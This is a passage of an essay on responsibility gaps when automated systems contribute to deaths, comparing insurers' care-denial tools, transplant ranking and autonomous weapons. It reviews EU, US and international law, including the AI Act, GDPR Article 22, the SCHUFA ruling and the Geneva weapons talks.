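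A decision-maker can foresee deaths without being to blame for them. A health service that expects a vaccine to kill a few children can still justify using it if far more would die without it. But a decision-maker who has a forecast can't claim that she couldn't have known, so she has to argue that the deaths were worth accepting. One of Matthias's own examples supports this. The designer of a program that detects lung cancer makes it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. Matthias says that nobody can justly blame the designer for the false alarms. The designer expected them, so his defence is that he made a good choice.

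There is no public evidence that any insurer has prepared such a forecast. Legislators sometimes receive one, as two senators did before the 2025 Medicaid law passed. Projections of deaths from the law differ widely, but even the low ones exceed 1,000 a year, so its supporters would find it hard to call the deaths unforeseeable.

Forecasts can also narrow the gap in war. If tests show that a weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter in one of every 50 attacks, a commander who orders 100 attacks should expect two such mistakes. He is in much the same position as Sparrow's artillery officer. Schulzke goes further in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* and argues that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem. Armies have an advantage because they decide in advance who answers for what, while an insurer, its software vendor and its regulator have no common superior.

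But good forecasts are harder to make in war. An insurer ends care for thousands of similar patients in similar conditions, and it can find out later who died. A weapon may face an enemy who disguises vehicles to deceive its sensors, in a place where nobody has tested it, and the army may never learn whom it killed. Unforeseeable outcomes are therefore more likely in war, and nobody will be to blame for some of them. An insurer can also delay a new policy for six months to study the risks, but a commander under attack cannot wait. So the culpability gap is probably narrower in allocation than in war, at least for large and repeated decisions.

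### What the families still can't find out

Suppose the executive publishes the forecast and accepts the blame for 20 deaths. A man whose mother was among the 1,020 patients who died now knows who is responsible for 20 of the deaths, but not whether the insurer killed his mother. With only a 2 per cent chance that it did, he will probably never know. Sparrow worried about roughly the reverse situation, in which the relatives know what killed the soldiers but have no one to hold responsible.

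This is also awkward for Kiener's account. On his account, the insurer must answer for harm it helped to cause, so it owes an explanation to 20 families whom nobody can identify, and perhaps nothing to the other 1,000. But Kiener says only that causing harm is enough to make someone answerable, not that it is necessary. He could add that people must answer for a danger they knowingly create. The insurer certainly increased the danger to the patients as a group, so it would then owe an explanation to every family and to the survivors.

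An honest explanation from the insurer could include what the tool predicted for the son's mother, who reviewed her file and for how long, and whether anyone had noted that she might fall. It could also include how many deaths the insurer had expected and what it did with the money. This would show him how the insurer had treated her, though it wouldn't prove that she would have lived.

Compensation can solve part of the remaining problem. If the insurer valued each of the 20 lives at $10 million and divided the total equally, each of the 1,020 families would get about $196,000. The insurer would then pay for all the harm it did, but most of the money would go to families it had not harmed, and the 20 families it had harmed would get about a fiftieth of their loss. However much he was paid, the son still wouldn't know whether to be angry about his mother's death or only about the risk.

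### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are good. His argument begins with tragic choices, in which people can't fulfil all their duties and do something regrettable whatever they choose. His main example is triage. Two patients, aged 80 and 50, need a doctor immediately, and she has time to save only one. Even if she has excellent reasons for her choice, she has let down a patient who depended on her.

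Danaher says people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, which is comforting but dishonest. They can make the choice and live with it, which is honest but can be a terrible burden. Or they can leave it to somebody else, who then carries the burden. If they leave it to a machine, nobody has to carry it, but this works only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the choice in the way a doctor would have been. Danaher doesn't claim this is always worth it, and he warns that some automated systems make tragic choices harder.

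Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, sees a further benefit, since people who stay in charge of tragic choices can become scapegoats. She recalls an argument that fully self-driving cars shouldn't have steering wheels because passengers would blame themselves for a fatal crash that nobody could have reacted to in time.

Of the decisions compared here, a transplant list fits Danaher's argument best, because surgeons who had to choose among their own dying patients every week would suffer for it. But the surgeons' relief comes mainly from having a rule, and a rule doesn't have to create a gap in responsibility. A lottery or a printed points table would relieve them too. Someone also has to write the rule, which can itself be a tragic choice. When British officials decided to count only five years of survival, the consequences for young patients were grave. It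 is even more important for those officials to answer for the ranking if surgeons don't have to.

When the executive refuses care to save money, her duty to provide the care that patients paid for conflicts with her wish to spend less. This conflict is not tragic, because she can fulfil her duty by paying. If she feels guilty about the deaths, her guilt is a good reason to stop refusing care. Danaher's argument could help her only if the savings paid for other patients' treatment and there was no other way to fund it.

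A military strike can be tragic. An officer may have to choose between bombing a rocket crew in a crowded street and letting the crew fire at a crowded street elsewhere. Innocent people may die whatever he decides, and he may never get over it. Handing the decision to a machine would spare him that distress, but other people would suffer for it.

If a patient dies because a machine ranked him second, the hospital can tell his family that two people needed the only ventilator. The relatives of the people killed in the street will want to know why someone thought killing the rocket crew was worth those lives, and if using a machine meant that nobody was responsible, nobody could tell them. The burden of responsibility also helps before the decision is made, because an officer who dreads killing bystanders has a strong reason to look for another way to stop the rocket.

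## Do laws treat the two alike?

The relatives of a patient who died after an automated system refused them treatment would have to rely on quite different laws from the relatives of someone killed by an autonomous weapon. Rules on allocation are mostly meant to ensure that a person considers each refusal, and they contain almost nothing about how many people may die. The law of war requires commanders to weigh the expected civilian deaths before an attack, but no general rule requires a person to choose each target.

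### European rules on allocation

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets special duties for "high-risk" systems. Among these, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also lists software for emergency triage and for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission gives the example of a program that decides who is eligible for a preventive health screening. A program that ranks patients for livers in a public health service would presumably count too.

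The insurance item covers assessing a customer's risk and setting prices, but does not mention decisions about whether to keep paying for someone's care. A private insurer that used a tool like nH Predict to stop covering rehabilitation might therefore escape the high-risk duties, while a public agency using the same tool probably would not. The Act may also not cover very simple systems. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which fairly describes Robodebt's averaging.

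The Act does not cover weapons, because it excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", a clause quoted on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog. The preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that national security is each member state's own responsibility and that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force. Neither reason implies that deaths from weapons matter less. The exclusion depends on whether the software's purpose is military, not on what it decides, so an army's program for ranking its wounded is also excluded.

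The duties for the listed systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. For systems already in use by then, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private insurer that installs a pricing tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to comply.

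An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a benefit or a course of treatment would surely count as such an effect. But the right has exceptions, for example where the person explicitly consents, or where a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.

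The word "solely" leaves a loophole if a human formally signs off each decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. As the law firm Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains, the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that has the final say on the loan "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, the agency could have said that it only prepared the decision, and nobody would have owed the customer the protections of Article 22. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

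Suppose a vendor's tool predicts that a European patient will need 17 days of rehabilitation, and her insurer nearly always stops paying on the predicted day. Under the court's reasoning, the prediction may count as the automated decision, even if a nurse signs every letter. It probably doesn't count if nurses often choose a different date. The court didn't specify what percentage of cases must follow the prediction, and the patient would need the insurer's records to show how often its staff disagreed with the tool.

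The European Commission later proposed weakening Article 22 as part of a wider reform of digital law. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, a draft compromise among member states dropped that proposal.

### American rules on refusing care

American rules are more specific about insurers. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, explains that regulations from 2023 bar Medicare Advantage insurers from using software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances to decide whether care is medically necessary. A health professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity. An insurer therefore may not end a stay simply because similar patients usually leave after 17 days. It may still consult a prediction based on those patients, and the lawsuit against UnitedHealth shows how hard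 it is for outsiders to know whether an insurer has gone further and simply followed the prediction.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so. Insurers must also review their tools periodically for accuracy.

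By late April 2026, nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions. DHInsights' *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (2026) lists the other eight as Alabama, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington, which include both Republican and Democratic states. Alabama makes insurers consider the patient's own clinical history, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated system at any time. In Illinois only a "clinical peer" may refuse care as medically unnecessary, but the rule does not restrict approvals. Heyns's argument supports treating refusals and approvals differently in this way.

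These laws leave large gaps. Federal law generally exempts employers' self-insured plans from state insurance rules, and these plans cover most workers who get insurance through an employer. The plans must give every claim a "full and fair" review, but KFF notes that regulators have not yet explained what this means for AI. The Department of Labor sued one large claims administrator for automatically refusing claims in bulk, and the settlement compensated patients.

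Almost all the state laws concern judgments of medical necessity, so they may not stop software from refusing a treatment because the policy excludes it. They also don't help someone who loses Medicaid because a computer finds no record of 80 hours' work, since that isn't a medical judgment. That person can ask for a hearing, but has to be well enough to do so and know how. The Trump administration is testing AI in traditional Medicare through WISeR and wants Congress to override many state AI laws.

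### The law of war and the Geneva talks

Commanders have legal duties whatever weapon they use. They may attack only fighters and military objectives, and must spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The rules of proportionality and precaution protect nearby civilians. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether using a new weapon would break international law.

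None of these rules requires a human to pick each target. The ICRC argues that the duties fall on people, who therefore need to understand a weapon well enough to foresee what it will attack. A separate 1997 treaty bans one kind of autonomous weapon, the anti-personnel mine, but several European states have recently withdrawn from it.

Many governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate such rules. The legal news service JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already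 governs these weapons.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference cut back the text. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

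A group of government experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, and Russia or the United States could block it then too. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

Russia is right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but a weapon could comply with that law and still be open to the dignity objection.

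### Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

The rules on allocation rely mainly on human review as a safeguard, and the ICRC wants "meaningful human control" over weapons. Either safeguard protects people only if reviewers disagree with the software when it is wrong.

There is good reason to doubt that human reviewers provide real oversight in either case. Cigna's doctors and the officer checking names from Lavender spent only seconds on each case. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also warned that a person's approval can make a flawed system look legitimate.

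But reviewers can do better when they have other information to check a score against. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff at an American child welfare hotline, whose software sometimes showed the wrong risk score because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and the family's records. An insurer's reviewer who sees only a diagnosis and a predicted date is much less likely to notice a mistake.

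Appeals also show that a second review can change the result. In 2023, Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12 per cent of refused prior authorisation requests, and insurers at least partly reversed more than 80 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. Some of these patients probably sent in new documents, so the first reviewer was not always at fault. A safeguard that depends on appeals also does not protect the large majority of patients who never appeal.

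The AI Act tries to improve the first review. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that supply these systems and so does too little about bias that comes from a system's design or the setting in which people use it. An insurer's reviewer who is short of time and loses pay for approving long stays may still sign the refusal despite being aware of automation bias.

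Counting how often reviewers override the software would not show whether review works. If they change 1 per cent of refusals, the tool may be nearly perfect, or the reviewers may be approving refusals without reading them. An insurer could test its reviewers by taking 100 old files of patients who clearly needed more care, marking them for refusal, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. An army could run such a test in training by adding known civilians to a list of proposed targets. None of these laws specifically requires a test of this kind.

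### Who has to estimate the deaths?

None of these allocation rules requires an operator to estimate how many deaths its system will cause. The AI Act comes closest. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and insurers that use high-risk pricing systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, and to describe the "specific risks of harm" to the groups likely to be affected. An honest operator might list death among those risks but would not have to give a number.

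According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, once a high-risk system is in use, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must report a death as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The report is due no more than ten days after the provider or the system's user learns of the incident. Even if the Act covered the tool in the insurance case, the vendor would probably not have to report any of the 20 deaths.

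The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A tool that ends care exactly as the insurer intended has not deviated. Another test in the draft is whether the particular harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the incident. For a typical patient among the 1,020 who died, the chance that they would have survived without the decision is only about 2 per cent.

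One stated purpose of reporting is to spot "potentially harmful patterns" early, but no single case will reveal a small rise in many people's risk. The vendor might still have to report a large-scale breach of fundamental rights. That would depend on whether somebody had broken a law protecting those rights, not on the number of deaths.

To apply the rule of proportionality, however, a commander needs some idea of how many civilians will die. The estimate may be as crude as Israel's calculation from phone use, and the commander need not publish it. But a commander who made no attempt to assess the danger to civilians would break the law, whereas an insurer could comply with every allocation rule described here without ever looking at its patients' death rate.

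The best explanation for this difference is that lawmakers treat an attack as killing people and a refusal of care as failing to help them. If a refusal only lets an illness take its course, the main legal question is whether the patient was entitled to the care, which a careful reviewer can answer. But someone has to justify the civilian deaths an attack causes, and the justification depends on how many there are. Intention can't explain the difference, because the rule of proportionality concerns civilian deaths that nobody intends. The distinction between identified and statistical lives can't explain it either, since the commander's estimate is also a number of people without names.

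The laws also seem to assume that patients and fighters have different claims to individual attention. A patient's entitlement depends on her own condition and policy. A fighter is a lawful target because of his role, so the officer has to establish that he is a fighter but need not consider whether this man deserves to be spared. As a result, the law is more likely to guarantee a human decision to someone losing a week of nursing care than to someone about to be killed, which is almost the reverse of what the dignity objection would suggest.

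Some of these differences have more to do with politics than morality. The EU left weapons out of the AI Act partly because its members control their own defence, and the Geneva text is weak because a few powerful states could veto a stronger one. Insurance law developed around contracts and disputes over individual claims, so the people who shaped it had little reason to consider deaths across thousands of patients.

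The assumption that refusing care is merely failing to help is least convincing when patients have already paid for the care. Civilian law also already involves estimating deaths, since American regulators routinely do it when they set safety standards for cars and aircraft. An insurer with thousands of past patients' records could usually estimate deaths better than a commander planning an air strike.
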